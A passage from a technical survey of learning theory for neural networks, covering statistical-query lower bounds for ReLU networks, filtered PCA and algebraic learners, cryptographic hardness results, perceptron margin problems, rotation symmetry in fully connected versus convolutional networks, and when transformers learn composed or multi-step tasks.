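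The exponent contains only log k because the construction uses 2ˢ units for s coordinates. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, get k itself into the exponent by hiding a function of two coordinates in a random plane. Take eight units whose weight vectors lie 45° apart in the plane, with output weights alternating between +1 and −1. If u and v are the coordinates in the plane, the output is

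min(|u|, |v|) − (√2 − 1) · max(|u|, |v|).

This function changes sign eight times in one full turn around the plane and has no correlation with any polynomial of degree three or less. Two random planes in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and the correlation between the functions defined on them scales as the fourth power of the planes' closeness. If the closeness is 0.05, the correlation is on the order of six in a million. With 64 units the exponent is 32, whereas the networks of Goel and colleagues have a lowest degree of only 6 at that size.

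In general, a CSQ algorithm that reaches a small constant error needs either a tolerance of d^(−Ω(k)) or a number of queries exponential in a power of d. Under the usual conversion from tolerance to examples, that tolerance corresponds to d^(Ω(k)) examples.

Goel and colleagues also ran gradient descent on data from their construction, with 14 inputs and 6,000 training examples. The target had 128 tanh units and the trained network had 640. The training error fell almost to zero while the test error stayed high. The data contained enough information to identify the target, since a learner who knew the construction could use a single exact label to pick the right subset among 3,432 candidates. But the experiment doesn't show whether gradient descent would have succeeded with more data.

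Neither theorem covers stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on single examples. Goel and colleagues point out that an unconditional bound for SGD on every architecture would prove P ≠ NP, because SGD on a suitable network can simulate any efficient learner.

For classification, Goel and colleagues extend the d^(Ω(log k)) bound to all statistical query (SQ) algorithms, even if they only have to beat chance by one over a polynomial. Each label is +1 or −1 at random, and its average for a given input is a squashed version of the network's output, such as tanh(f(x)). The bound extends because general SQ algorithms have no advantage over correlational ones when labels are ±1 and the input distribution is known. Testing every subset takes about d^(O(log k)) time on these targets. The problem closely resembles sparse parity with some wrong labels, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for either,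 so this bound does not separate gradient descent from other algorithms.

### Filtered PCA

With real-valued labels, a learner can get past the correlational bounds by transforming the labels. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2020), in *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable*, do this with a method called filtered PCA, after principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. It estimates the average of the matrix

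ψ(y)(xxᵀ − I),

where ψ is some function of the label y. Directions that do not affect the label contribute zero, whatever ψ is. Every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue therefore lies in the hidden subspace, the space spanned by the weight vectors of the first layer.

If ψ(y) = y, each entry of the matrix is a correlational query, and for the hard networks the whole matrix is zero. Chen and colleagues instead set ψ(y) to 1 when |y| exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A function of limited steepness can produce a large label only when the input is large in the hidden directions, so the examples with ψ(y) = 1 are stretched along those directions.

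In the eight-unit network, for example, the output is at most 0.414 times the input's distance from the origin within the hidden plane, so the labels larger than 0.5 in absolute value, about 14% of the total, all come from inputs at a distance above 1.2. The matrix then has two eigenvalues of about 0.175, whose eigenvectors span the plane, and all the others are zero. With d = 1,000, a sample of 50,000 examples is enough for the two leading eigenvectors to have a cosine of about 0.9 with the plane. The lowest degree of 4 suggests that a method limited to correlations would need about d² examples, or a million.

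In other networks, a single threshold may reveal only one hidden direction. Most of the proof shows how to find the rest one at a time. The algorithm then searches a fine grid of networks that depend only on the subspace it has found.

The number of examples is proportional to d and the running time to d², but both are multiplied by a factor exponential in the network's size and in 1/ε, where ε is the allowed squared error. If the norms of the weight matrices have a constant product, the factor for the number of examples is

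exp(O(r³/ε² + rS)),

where r is the dimension of the hidden subspace and S the number of hidden units. For r = 2 and ε = 0.1, the first term alone gives e⁸⁰⁰, or about 10³⁴⁷, before constants. The guarantee is therefore useless in practice, though the eight-unit example suggests that it is far from tight.

Filtered PCA works for networks with any number of layers, and the weights may have any signs and be linearly dependent. The proof assumes exact labels, no biases, and a bound on how steep the function is. Some such bound is unavoidable because a steep network can be zero everywhere except in a thin wedge that random inputs almost never land in.

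For fixed k, the exponent of d is 2 for filtered PCA but grows with k for CSQ algorithms. If k grows like a small enough power of log d, the factor that depends on k stays polynomial in d and the gap between the two becomes superpolynomial. Chen and colleagues describe these networks as the first efficiently learnable ones that "gradient descent will fail to learn".

That description is too broad. Filtered PCA uses only averages, so it is an SQ algorithm, and SGD on a specially built network can simulate it. More ordinary training can also avoid the bound by reusing batches, as Lee and colleagues showed for functions that depend on one hidden direction.

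*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) extends such results to several hidden directions. Its main condition is that some transformation of the labels reveals all the hidden directions through a matrix like the one above. The eight-unit network meets this condition because one threshold reveals both directions. The algorithm in *The Generative Leap* (2025) finds the hidden directions of ReLU networks with the best possible dependence on d, though according to the paper the remaining factor may be exponential in the number of hidden directions. The separation is therefore proved for GD that makes only correlational queries, but not for GD that reuses its data.

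### Algebraic methods for one hidden layer

Positive output weights make the problem much easier. The average of y(xxᵀ − I) is then proportional to the sum of the matrices aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ, and these terms cannot cancel, so the average's leading eigenvectors give the important hidden directions without transforming the labels. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues used this in 2020 to learn these networks in time poly(d/ε) + (k/ε)^(O(k²)), even with random label noise.

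In the same year, *Small Covers for Near-Zero Sets of Polynomials and Learning Latent Variable Models* (2020) reduced the exponent from k² to log² k. A method from *Implicit High-Order Moment Tensor Estimation and Learning Latent Variable Models* (2024) is polynomial in d and k but exponential in a power of 1/ε. In October 2026, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*, removed the last superpolynomial factor. Their algorithm works as follows:

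1. Pick a random vector u and use high-degree moments of the data to estimate the sum of aᵢ⟨wᵢ, u⟩²ᵖwᵢwᵢᵀ. The power 2p amplifies differences between the hidden directions. If u is twice as well aligned with one of them as with the others, p = 5 multiplies that direction's relative weight by 1,024.
2. Take the leading eigenvector as a rough estimate of a hidden direction, and repeat with other vectors u to collect a list of candidates.
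3. Refine each candidate by keeping mostly examples with a small component along it. The remaining error then stands out, and the first two steps can estimate it.
4. Discard candidates that are far from every hidden direction or almost duplicate another one, leaving at most k. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the directions are accurate.
5. Fit the labels by least squares with a linear function plus one absolute-value function for each remaining direction.

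The vectors u have complex entries, which keeps the sampling error small enough that a polynomial number of examples suffices. The result is a network with at most 2k ReLU units plus a linear part.

*Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026), released the same month, also gives a polynomial-time learner. The learner tolerates label noise whose size depends on the input, as long as the noise has finite overall variance. If no positive network fits the average labels exactly, the learner's squared error beyond the noise is at most about k³ times that of the best positive network, up to logarithmic factors and ε.

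The algorithm of Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues can run on correlational statistical queries (CSQ) alone, so no CSQ bound can show that GD fails on positive networks. These algorithms do not establish whether GD from ordinary random weights learns all positive networks in polynomial time.

If the output weights have mixed signs, low-degree moments can cancel, as they do in the hard examples. *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Chen, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gave the first algorithm that runs in polynomial time for every constant k without conditions on the weights such as positivity or linear independence. *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2023) soon improved the running time to (dk/ε)^(O(k)). This result assumes that the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most 1, and it allows mean-zero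 random label noise.

Diakonikolas and Kane's method finds a subspace outside which all moments up to a degree proportional to k are small. Sums of k powers, a₁z₁ᵗ + … + a_kz_kᵗ, illustrate why this is enough. As t increases, these sums obey a linear recurrence, like the Fibonacci numbers, so if the first k are zero, all later ones are too. Diakonikolas and Kane prove a version for moments that are small but not exactly zero. They bound how fast errors can grow by using the fact that the recurrence's coefficients are Schur polynomials.

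This algorithm also uses only correlations, and its running time nearly matches the CSQ lower bound, so it gives no separation between gradient descent and other algorithms. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can learn networks with mixed signs and no biases in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε together.

### Networks that no efficient algorithm is expected to learn

*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) shows that wide ReLU networks with biases are hard to learn when there is a little noise, assuming the hardness of the same lattice problem that makes periodic functions hard to learn. A bias shifts the point where a unit switches on, so a row of ReLU units can reproduce a zigzag wave exactly over a long interval. The result requires the number of units to grow faster than √(d log d), where d is the input dimension. At d = 1,000, this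 expression is about 83.

Assuming the lattice problem is hard, no efficient algorithm can predict even slightly better than a constant if the labels contain Gaussian noise of any polynomially small size. Earlier work needed adversarial label errors to reach this conclusion for ReLU networks. Li and colleagues leave open only the case of exponentially small noise, where a noise-sensitive method like LLL might still work.

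With more layers, learning is hard even from exact labels. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) starts from a generator that turns n secret random bits into many more bits that look random. Each output bit depends on only a few secret bits, and their positions are public. An attacker can treat each list of positions as an input and the corresponding output bit as its label. A small network that contains the secret bits computes these labels, so an efficient learner would predict new ones and distinguish the generator's output from random bits. Daniely and Vardi adapt this argument to Gaussian inputs and networks with three hidden layers.

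Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, reduced the number of hidden layers to two. The sign of a Gaussian number is a fair random bit, which a network can approximate with a steep ramp. The ramp is wrong when the number is close to zero, so the network outputs zero there. Anyone with examples of a function on bits can give the bits random magnitudes to make Gaussian inputs, then compute the network's labels. An algorithm that learns the network would therefore also learn the original function.

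The original function in the cryptographic result for two-hidden-layer networks comes from learning with rounding. In that problem, the learner sees random vectors x together with ⟨w, x⟩ modulo a number q, rounded to a coarser scale, where w is a secret vector. Without the rounding, Gaussian elimination would find w. A polynomial-time learner for two-hidden-layer networks would solve this problem in quasipolynomial time, which cryptographers believe is impossible.

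Chen, Gollakota and colleagues start from parities instead and prove, without any assumption, that no efficient statistical-query (SQ) algorithm learns two-hidden-layer networks. Earlier work by Santosh Vempala and John Wilmes had suggested that such a bound was impossible for exact real-valued labels. When the functions in a class almost never agree with one another, a single example identifies the target, so an algorithm can use a query to get any bit of the target's description. A few queries then reveal the target, though each may take enormous computing time. This method doesn't work on the new networks because they all output zero on a noticeable fraction of inputs.

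Gaussian elimination can still learn the networks that encode parities, because the learner can read the bits from the signs of the inputs and ignore examples with a coordinate near zero. The separation for parities therefore also holds for these networks, and it still depends on exact labels and on large batches with coarse gradients. For two-hidden-layer networks in general, GD is probably no worse than other algorithms, because no efficient algorithm is likely to exist.

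Filtered PCA also learns networks with two hidden layers, but it assumes they have no biases and is fast only when their size is essentially fixed. The networks that are hard to learn have biases, and their size grows polynomially with d.

The table assumes Gaussian inputs. "Separation" refers to superpolynomial gaps, and "large" means that the number of units grows polynomially with d.

| Target network | Bound for GD or SQ algorithms | Best known algorithm | Separation |
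|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, positive output weights, no biases | no superpolynomial CSQ bound is possible | time poly(d, k, 1/ε) | ruled out for CSQ algorithms |
| One hidden layer, mixed signs, no biases, k growing very slowly | CSQ: d^(Ω(k)) | filtered PCA: d² times a factor exponential in a polynomial of k and 1/ε | proved for CSQ algorithms, but not for GD that reuses data |
| One hidden layer, mixed signs, no biases, large | CSQ: d^(Ω(k)) | time (dk/ε)^(O(k)) | open |
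| One hidden layer, random ±1 labels, large | SQ: d^(Ω(log k)) | for the hard examples, testing all subsets in time d^(O(log k)) | open |
| One hidden layer with biases and slight noise, large | hard for every efficient learner | none efficient | ruled out if lattice problems are hard |
| Two hidden layers, encoding parities, exact labels | SQ: superpolynomial | Gaussian elimination | proved for SQ algorithms |
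| Two hidden layers in general, exact labels, large | SQ: superpolynomial | none efficient | ruled out if learning with rounding is hard |

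## Linear classifiers: tiny margins and a single relevant input

In the hard cases so far, the label has almost no correlation with anything the network computes early in training. Gradient descent can also be slow when the correlation is strong, as with linear classifiers whose two classes almost touch and targets that copy one of many inputs.

### Exponentially large weights

A linear classifier on n bits outputs +1 if w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ is at least a threshold θ, and −1 otherwise. The function ODD-MAX-BIT outputs +1 if the highest-numbered active bit is in an odd position, and −1 if the position is even or no bit is active. A linear classifier can compute it with weights 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, because each weight is larger in magnitude than all the earlier ones together.

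The weights can grow a little more slowly than this, but they still grow exponentially. With five bits, six inputs are enough to force them up:

| Active bits | Label | Requirement | Smallest integer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | 0 < θ | θ = 1 |
| 1 | +1 | w₁ ≥ θ | w₁ = 1 |
| 1, 2 | −1 | w₁ + w₂ < θ | w₂ = −1 |
| 2, 3 | +1 | w₂ + w₃ ≥ θ | w₃ = 2 |
| 1, 3, 4 | −1 | w₁ + w₃ + w₄ < θ | w₄ = −3 |
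| 2, 4, 5 | +1 | w₂ + w₄ + w₅ ≥ θ | w₅ = 5 |

These are the Fibonacci numbers with alternating signs, and a larger θ only makes them bigger. For n = 50, the last weight must be at least 12.6 billion. *Perceptron, Winnow, and PAC Learning* (Servedio, 2002) proves the same kind of growth for a closely related function. The margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest input, is correspondingly small. For n = 50, it is at most 3 × 10⁻¹¹, although the inputs are up to seven units long.

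The perceptron is the classic rule for training a linear classifier. It starts with all weights at zero and changes them only after a mistake, adding the input to the weights if the label is +1 and subtracting it if the label is −1. This is SGD on single examples with a simple loss. The learning rate makes no difference because it only rescales the weights. Each update changes a weight by at most one, so for n = 50 the perceptron needs at least 12.6 billion updates to compute the function exactly. The standard convergence theorem guarantees only that it finishes within about 5 × 10²² updates. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it would never finish for n ≥ 37, because adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves that number unchanged.

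Linear programming solves the same problem in polynomial time. Each example gives one linear inequality in the n weights and the threshold, and any solution to all the inequalities classifies every example correctly. The running time depends on the number of digits in the weights rather than on their size, and 12.6 billion takes only 34 bits. Since the VC dimension of linear classifiers is n + 1, a number of examples roughly proportional to n is enough for small test error.

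### Which inputs make the failure matter

On uniformly random inputs, the perceptron's slowness hardly affects test error. The highest seven bits are all zero on fewer than 1% of inputs, so a classifier that uses those seven correctly and ignores the rest has a test error below 1%. Servedio proves that the perceptron efficiently learns ODD-MAX-BIT and all similar "nested" functions under this distribution. Few inputs lie close to the boundary, so most updates make real progress, and on the order of n²/ε² updates are enough to reach test error ε.

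Servedio also proves that the perceptron does not efficiently learn every linear classifier on uniform inputs. But the proof requires the learner to reach a test error below 1/2ⁿ, which means classifying every input correctly.

The failure matters when the data concentrate near the boundary. Suppose each input is drawn uniformly from the n + 1 inputs in the table, extended to n bits. A test error below 1/(n + 1) then requires classifying all of them correctly, which requires the exponentially large weights. For n = 50, the perceptron needs billions of updates to get its error below 1/51, or about 2%, even though there are only 51 different inputs. *Identification Criteria and Lower Bounds for Perceptron-Like Learning Rules* (Schmitt, 1998) uses a nested function and a distribution of this kind to show that the perceptron is not an efficient PAC learner. The argument does not rule out reaching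 a larger error, such as 10%, quickly.

### Gradient descent on the logistic loss

The logistic loss on an example is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the label times (w·x − θ). Its derivative with respect to any weight is at most 1 in absolute value when the inputs are bits, so GD with learning rate γ moves each weight by at most γ per step. m must be at least 1 on each of the 51 inputs to give every correct label a probability of at least 73%. The last weight must then be at least 25 billion, so GD with a learning rate of 1 needs at least 25 billion steps.

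GD may classify the inputs correctly before its predictions are this confident, since its weights do not have to be integers. The usual guarantee of correct classification requires on the order of 1/margin² steps, which is about 10²¹ here.

Daniel Soudry and co-authors proved in 2018 that, on separable data, gradient descent moves the direction of the weights toward the direction with the largest margin. But the remaining distance shrinks only like 1/log t after t steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. Dividing each gradient by the current loss makes this convergence much faster.

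### Ways around a small margin

A modified perceptron from *A Polynomial-time Rescaling Algorithm for Solving Linear Programs* (Dunagan and Vempala, 2002) can avoid the exponential running time. It periodically stretches the space to widen the set of correct weight vectors, then continues with ordinary updates. *An Efficient Re-scaled Perceptron Algorithm for Conic Systems* (Belloni, Freund and Vempala) explains that if this set initially has width τ, the plain perceptron needs up to 1/τ² iterations and the rescaled one about n ln(1/τ). For ODD-MAX-BIT on 50 bits, τ is around 10⁻¹¹, so the plain perceptron needs up to about 10²² iterations and the rescaled one about 1,300, although each rescaled iteration includes many updates.

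*A Deterministic Rescaled Perceptron Algorithm* (2013) gives a bound on the number of updates that is proportional to n⁵ log(1/τ). For n = 100, this is about 5 × 10¹¹ updates, ignoring constants, whereas the plain perceptron needs at least 3.5 × 10²⁰.

SQ algorithms can learn linear classifiers, also called halfspaces, under every input distribution. In an SQ version of the perceptron, the learner asks for the average of the label times the input over all the examples it currently misclassifies, and updates on that average instead of on a single example. *Statistical Query Algorithms for Mean Vector Estimation and Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2015) analyzes this version, whose number of updates still depends on the margin.

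*A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Learning Noisy Linear Threshold Functions* (Blum, Frieze and colleagues, 1998) removed this dependence. Its algorithm discards a small fraction of outlying inputs and rescales the space so that a reasonable share of the others lies well away from the boundary. It learns to classify those, then repeats this on the rest. This works even if a constant fraction of the labels is wrong. SGD on a suitable network can imitate any SQ algorithm, including this one, so small margins do not give a superpolynomial separation that holds for every network.

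A small ReLU network can compute ODD-MAX-BIT without the margin problem. The unit σ(xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁ − … − xₙ) outputs 1 if bit i is the highest active bit and 0 otherwise. Adding up n such units, one for each bit, with alternating signs gives the function, and no weight is larger than 1 in absolute value. This construction doesn't show whether GD would find these weights from a random start.

Adding products of up to d bits as extra inputs to a linear classifier helps much less. *Attribute-Efficient Learning and Weight-Degree Tradeoffs for Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Servedio, Tan and Thaler, 2012) shows that the integer weights still add up to at least 2^(Ω(√(n/d))), which is superpolynomial unless d is at least about n/(log n)².

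Nick Littlestone's Winnow algorithm multiplies weights instead of adding to them. When it wrongly answers −1, it multiplies the weights of the active inputs by a factor α > 1, and when it wrongly answers +1, it divides them by α. With α = 2, a weight can grow from 1 past 12.6 billion in 34 updates. But Servedio constructs a classifier in which one weight must be larger than another by less than one part in a billion when n = 50. If all weights start equal, α must be at least that close to 1, and Winnow then needs about 40 billion updates to make other weights large enough. Servedio proves a similar result for every choice of positive starting weights.

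Servedio conjectures that no "local" rule can efficiently learn all linear classifiers. In a local rule, the change to each weight depends only on that weight, its input, the weighted sum and the label. The perceptron and Winnow are local, but linear programming is not.

### One relevant input out of d

Suppose the label equals one of d inputs, and the learner does not know which. If the inputs are random ±1 values, the label is a parity of a single bit, and for d = 1,000, 20 examples are enough to identify the right input with 99.9% probability.

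Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020), in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*, prove that a network with a fully connected first layer needs on the order of d examples. The reason is a symmetry, as in the results on fixed parities, but this time it involves rotations:

1. On each example, the gradient for a first-layer unit's weights is a multiple of the input x. Rotating all the inputs and the starting weights therefore rotates the trained weights in the same way and leaves every output unchanged.
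2. If the starting weights are zero, or equally likely to point in any direction, rotating only the inputs does not change the distribution of the predictions either. The network has no way to favor the original axes.
3. Let the inputs be the rows of a Hadamard matrix, which are d perpendicular lists of ±1 values. A rotation turns them, up to length, into the d coordinate axes. Each training example then reveals the label of one axis and almost nothing about the labels of the others.

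After k training examples, the expected squared error over all d rows is at least 1 − k/(d − 1), whereas always answering 0 gives an error of 1. With d = 1,024 and 512 examples, the error is at least about ½. The bound holds for any depth, width and number of training steps, even with exact gradients.

For Gaussian inputs, the corresponding bound is (1 − k/d)². Ordinary least squares, which solves for the weights directly, has exactly this error. The bound therefore applies to every method with the same symmetry, whether or not it uses gradients. A learner that checks each input separately needs only one Gaussian example, because only one input equals the label.

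The symmetric start is essential because other starting weights could already encode the target, as they could for a fixed parity. Warmuth and colleagues can drop this assumption only for linear networks with at most two layers, by averaging the error over all d possible targets.

Multiplicative updates favor the axes because they change each weight in proportion to its current size. In *The Perceptron algorithm versus Winnow*, Kivinen, Warmuth and Auer compare the perceptron's additive updates with Winnow's multiplicative ones when the target is an OR of k out of d inputs. An adversary can force the perceptron to make on the order of kd mistakes, while Winnow makes at most on the order of k log d. For k = 5 and d = 1,000, these bounds are 5,000 and about 35, up to constant factors.

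### Convolutional networks

The same symmetry separates fully connected networks from convolutional ones, which apply the same small filter at every position of the input. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, consider inputs of 2d Gaussian numbers, labeled by whether the first d or the last d have the larger sum of squares.

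A fully connected network trained by SGD from Gaussian initial weights needs at least on the order of d² examples to reach a certain constant error. It does equally well on every rotated version of the task, so to learn one version it must be able to learn all of them. These versions have at least d(d − 1)/2 degrees of freedom (about 500,000 for d = 1,000), and each label supplies at most one bit of information.

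The number of examples a two-layer convolutional network needs does not depend on d, because its architecture already squares every input and adds up the squares in each half. The network has to learn only how to weight the two sums.

Li and colleagues tested a version of this task on color images with 3,072 numbers each, labeled by whether the first color channel had a larger norm than the second. Convolutional networks consistently did better than fully connected ones, on both Gaussian noise and real photographs.

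In their theorem for real-valued labels, the target is a weighted sum of the squares of d Gaussian inputs. Any rotation-symmetric method then needs at least (1 − ε)d(d + 3)/2 − 1 examples to reduce the squared error to a fraction ε of its starting value. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 451,000 examples, while a suitable convolutional network needs at most 1,000.

These bounds do not cover Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight and so breaks the rotation symmetry. But Adam still treats all orderings of the inputs alike, and this can also increase the number of examples it needs. Li and colleagues describe a task in which each image is a row of d pixels, two of them white, and the learner has to tell whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one pixel between them. Any method that treats all orderings alike needs at least d/10 examples to reach 25% error.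 For d = 1,000 that is 100 examples, while nine are enough for a convolutional network to learn the task perfectly with 99% probability.

### SGD on a sparse network

SGD itself can learn the single relevant input from about log d examples if the network has fewer connections. Take a linear unit and replace each weight wᵢ by uᵢ², which corresponds to a chain of two connections with the same weight. Warmuth and colleagues call this a "spindly" network. If gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ, the derivative with respect to uᵢ is 2uᵢgᵢ, so a step of SGD changes uᵢ to

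uᵢ(1 − 2γgᵢ).

The additive step on uᵢ is thus a multiplicative update. Suppose that d = 1,024, every wᵢ starts at 1/1,024, the learning rate is 0.1 and the loss is half the squared error. While the output is small, each example multiplies the weight of the relevant input by about 1.44. At this rate, that weight would reach 1 after 19 examples. Each example multiplies each of the other weights by 1.44 or 0.64 at random, so they typically shrink by about 4% per example.

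Ehsan Amid and Manfred Warmuth proved in 2020 that the expected squared error of such a network after k examples is at most on the order of (log d)/k. Their proof requires inputs between 0 and 1 and clips the predictions to a fixed range. The lower bound for fully connected networks also holds for 0/1 inputs, with every error divided by four, so the two bounds can be compared. In experiments, the spindly network learned just as quickly from random ±1 inputs, which the proof does not cover.

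As with matrix averages and tensor PCA, an SQ bound overstates the difficulty here. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* considers vector-valued queries, which seem a natural model of gradients. A query assigns each example a vector of length at most 1, and the learner receives the average vector with an error of length at most τ. Finding the relevant input among d random ±1 inputs then takes at least τ²d/2 queries. For d = 1,000,000 and τ = 0.1, this is 5,000 queries, although 30 examples are enough to identify the input. A smaller τ reduces the number of queries but corresponds to more examples, so the predicted number of queries or examples is still polynomial in d.

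The prediction fails because it is based on the total length of the error. Take the query yx/√d, where y is the label. Its expected value is 1/√d in the relevant position and zero elsewhere, so for d = 1,000 it has length about 0.03. An average over 20 examples has an error of length about 0.22, seven times as large. But this error is spread over 999 positions, and the relevant position can still be identified because it is almost always the only one where all 20 values agree. Queries whose answers are single numbers avoid this problem. The learner can query the correlation of the label with each input separately, at a constant tolerance, and on the order of log d examples are enough to answer all d queries.

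## Composed functions and multi-step tasks in transformers

Some tasks take several steps, each using the result of the one before. Most research on whether gradient descent can learn such tasks concerns transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer passes a sequence of tokens, such as words or bits, through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions. Training adjusts how the network computes the weights.

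### Composing hidden and visible permutations

To work out when John plays from "John plays quarterback" and "the football game is on Sunday", a reader has to know that a quarterback plays football. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, turn this mix of given and remembered facts into a mathematical task. Both kinds of fact become permutations, which are rearrangements of N elements. The target consists of k hidden permutations π₁, …, π_k. Each input contains k visible permutations σ₁, …, σ_k and a starting element, and the label is the result of applying π₁, σ₁, π₂, σ₂ and so on in turn. Here is an instance with N = 3 and k = 2:

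| Permutation | 1 becomes | 2 becomes | 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ (hidden) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| σ₁ (in the input) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| π₂ (hidden) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| σ₂ (in the input) | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Starting from 1, the four rules give 2, 1, 3 and 2, so the label is 2. The learner receives σ₁, σ₂, the starting element and the label, but none of the steps in between.

Partial knowledge of the hidden permutations improves accuracy very little. If the learner's version of a hidden permutation is right for a fraction a of the elements, we score it as (Na − 1)/(N − 1), so a perfect version scores 1 and a random guess scores 0 on average. Because the visible permutations are random, the scores of the k steps multiply, and the learner's accuracy exceeds that of guessing by (1 − 1/N) times their product. With N = 5 and k = 16, a learner that has three of the five elements right in every hidden permutation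 scores ½ per step, and its accuracy is only about 1/80,000 higher than that of guessing.

Two randomly chosen targets are therefore almost uncorrelated, much like two parities. Wang and colleagues prove that any SQ algorithm needs either N^(Ω(k)) queries or a tolerance as small as N^(−Ω(k)). By the usual conversion, either the time or the number of examples is exponential in k. The information limit is far lower, roughly Nk examples up to a logarithmic factor. For N = 5 and k = 16, there are about 2 × 10³³ possible targets. Each label has five possible values, so 48 examples could in principle be enough to tell the targets apart.

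This separation is claimed but not proved. Wang and colleagues give no efficient algorithm that learns from k-fold examples alone, and none seems to be known. Gaussian elimination does not carry over because the order of composition matters for permutations of three or more elements, so the examples do not become linear equations. The task may be hard for every efficient learner.

### Adding easier examples

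A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can compute the k-fold composition exactly. The first layer computes each step, which is one hidden permutation followed by one visible one. Each later layer combines adjacent runs of steps into runs twice as long, so five layers are enough for k = 16.

Wang and colleagues prove that GD finds such a network if it also trains on shorter compositions. The first stage uses labels for single steps, the next for two steps, then four, and so on. Each stage takes one gradient step on the attention weights and one on the output weights. The number of examples is polynomial in k and N: k⁴N⁶, up to logarithmic factors. Training on all the lengths together from the start also works, because a layer gets almost no gradient until the layer below it has learned its part.

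In one experiment, a fairly standard transformer trained on 100,000 examples learned the 4-fold task from a mixture of 1-, 2- and 4-fold examples, but failed when all the examples were 4-fold. The proof uses a less realistic setup, in which the matrices that control what attention copies are fixed before training. Wang and colleagues show that these matrices would get no gradient on average if they started at zero.

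The easier examples help every learner. A single-step example contains the starting element, the visible permutation and the result, which together reveal one entry of a hidden permutation. For N = 5 and k = 16, a program that records these entries in a table would need about 400 random examples to collect all 80, while the guarantee for GD requires about a billion examples.

### The globality barrier

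Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose the globality degree as a general measure of which tasks transformers can learn. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with the frequency of each token in the whole input, carry non-negligible information about the label. A parity of k bits has degree k if k is at most half the input length, since any k − 1 bits give no information about the parity. The parity of all the input bits has a low degree because the number of ones determines it.

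Their main example is the cycle task. The input lists the edges of a graph in which the 2n vertices form either one cycle of length 2n or two cycles of length n. The learner has to say whether a path connects two given vertices, which are n edges apart if there is one cycle and in different cycles if there are two. Take the edges

1→4, 5→2, 4→6, 2→3, 6→1, 3→5

and the question whether a path leads from 1 to 2. Following the edges from 1 gives 4, 6 and then 1 again, so the answer is no. Any n − 1 edges look the same whether there are one or two cycles, so the globality degree is at least n.

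The cycle task also rules out shortcuts such as counting a vertex's edges, because every vertex has one edge in and one edge out. On random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 edges, a transformer reached over 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps, but apparently by using such shortcuts. On the cycle task, training time grew roughly exponentially with n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed for n = 7 and above within 100,000 steps of 512 fresh examples each, or about 51 million examples in total. A program solves the n = 7 case by following at most seven edges.

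Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer of polynomial size can efficiently learn to beat chance exactly when the globality degree stays bounded as the input grows. They prove only the negative direction, and only for a variant of the cycle task in which the graph has either one cycle of length 3n or three cycles of length n. The edges between successive groups of three vertices act as a random shuffle, so the learner has to compose n shuffles of three items. GD on the population gradient fails at this task if its gradients are noisy or its weights have limited precision. The cycle task is a single known function, so, as with the full parity, this failure depends on the network and its random initial weights. A network whose position markers identified the relevant tokens might do better.

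A scratchpad is text that the model writes before its answer. Transformers learn the cycle task easily when the training data include scratchpads that list the vertices along the path, because each new entry then depends on only a few tokens and the globality degree falls to 3. A scratchpad does not remove the barrier if training does not specify its contents, because the proof also covers that case.

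Even then, the model may learn the length of the solution along with the method. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on 24-vertex graphs in which the path took 6 steps. It was perfect on such graphs but failed when the path took 12 steps. They fixed this by hiding all but the latest step, so that the model's input has the same form at every step. The same change let a model trained on parities of up to 30 bits handle 50 to 55 bits, and one trained on additions of up to 10 digits handle 18 digits.

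### Learning parity from written steps

In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) prove how much intermediate steps help in learning parities. They pair up the k relevant bits, take the parity of each pair, and repeat this with the results until one value is left. For k = 8, this gives four values, then two, then the final label, and the training data contain all seven values.

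Their first result uses teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier values as inputs whenever it predicts the next one. A one-layer transformer then learns any k-bit parity in a single gradient step, from slightly more than d² examples for d input bits. Each intermediate value is the parity of two earlier tokens. Multiplying it by those two tokens gives 1 in every example, while multiplying it by any other pair gives a random sign. Over 4,096 examples, the products for the right pair add up to 4,096 and those for a wrong pair typically add up to about 64, so the right pair stands out in the gradient.

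Without teacher forcing, the model computes each value from its own earlier ones, so errors at lower levels carry into every level above. Kim and Suzuki add a filter that blanks out each level until the network has learned the level below it. The network then learns one level per gradient step, which takes three steps for k = 8. This version needs the same detailed labels, because the loss still compares every intermediate value with the correct one.

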